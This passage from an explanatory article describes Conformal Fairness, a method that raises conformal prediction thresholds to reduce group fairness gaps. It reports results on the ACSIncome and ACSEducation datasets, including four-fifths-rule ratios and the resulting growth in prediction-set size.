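- **Predictive equality** compares it only among people for whom the label is false.

The method starts from the standard conformal threshold. It measures the gaps on the calibration set, adds a margin for the set's limited size, and raises the threshold until the gaps are small enough. A variant does this separately for each label. Because the threshold never falls below the standard one, the method keeps the marginal coverage guarantee. It also doesn't need to know a new person's group. *FedCF* points out that the method aims to limit gaps for particular labels, not to equalise overall coverage.

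Vadlamani and colleagues divided the incomes in ACSIncome into four brackets and compared all nine race codes. They applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employment decisions. Here it means that a label should appear in each group's prediction sets at least 80% as often as in any other group's.

| Score | Lowest ratio, before | Lowest ratio, after | Brackets per set, before | Brackets per set, after |
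|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.397 | 0.797 | 2.21 | 2.67 |
| Regularised version | 0.387 | 0.790 | 2.17 | 2.75 |
| Simple probability score | 0.356 | 0.798 | 2.11 | 2.68 |

The ratio roughly doubled, to very close to 0.8, and the sets grew by 21% to 27%. On ACSEducation, a related task with six levels of education, the researchers limited differences in how much more likely a label becomes once it appears in a person's set. With the simple probability score, the largest difference fell from 0.319 to 0.038, and the average set grew from 2.83 to 3.66 labels.

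Conformal Fairness can address harms that equal coverage does not, such as leaving high incomes out of one group's prediction sets too often. But raising the threshold can only add labels to the sets. If every set contained all four income brackets, the gaps would be zero under all three criteria, but the sets would be useless because they would not rule out any income.
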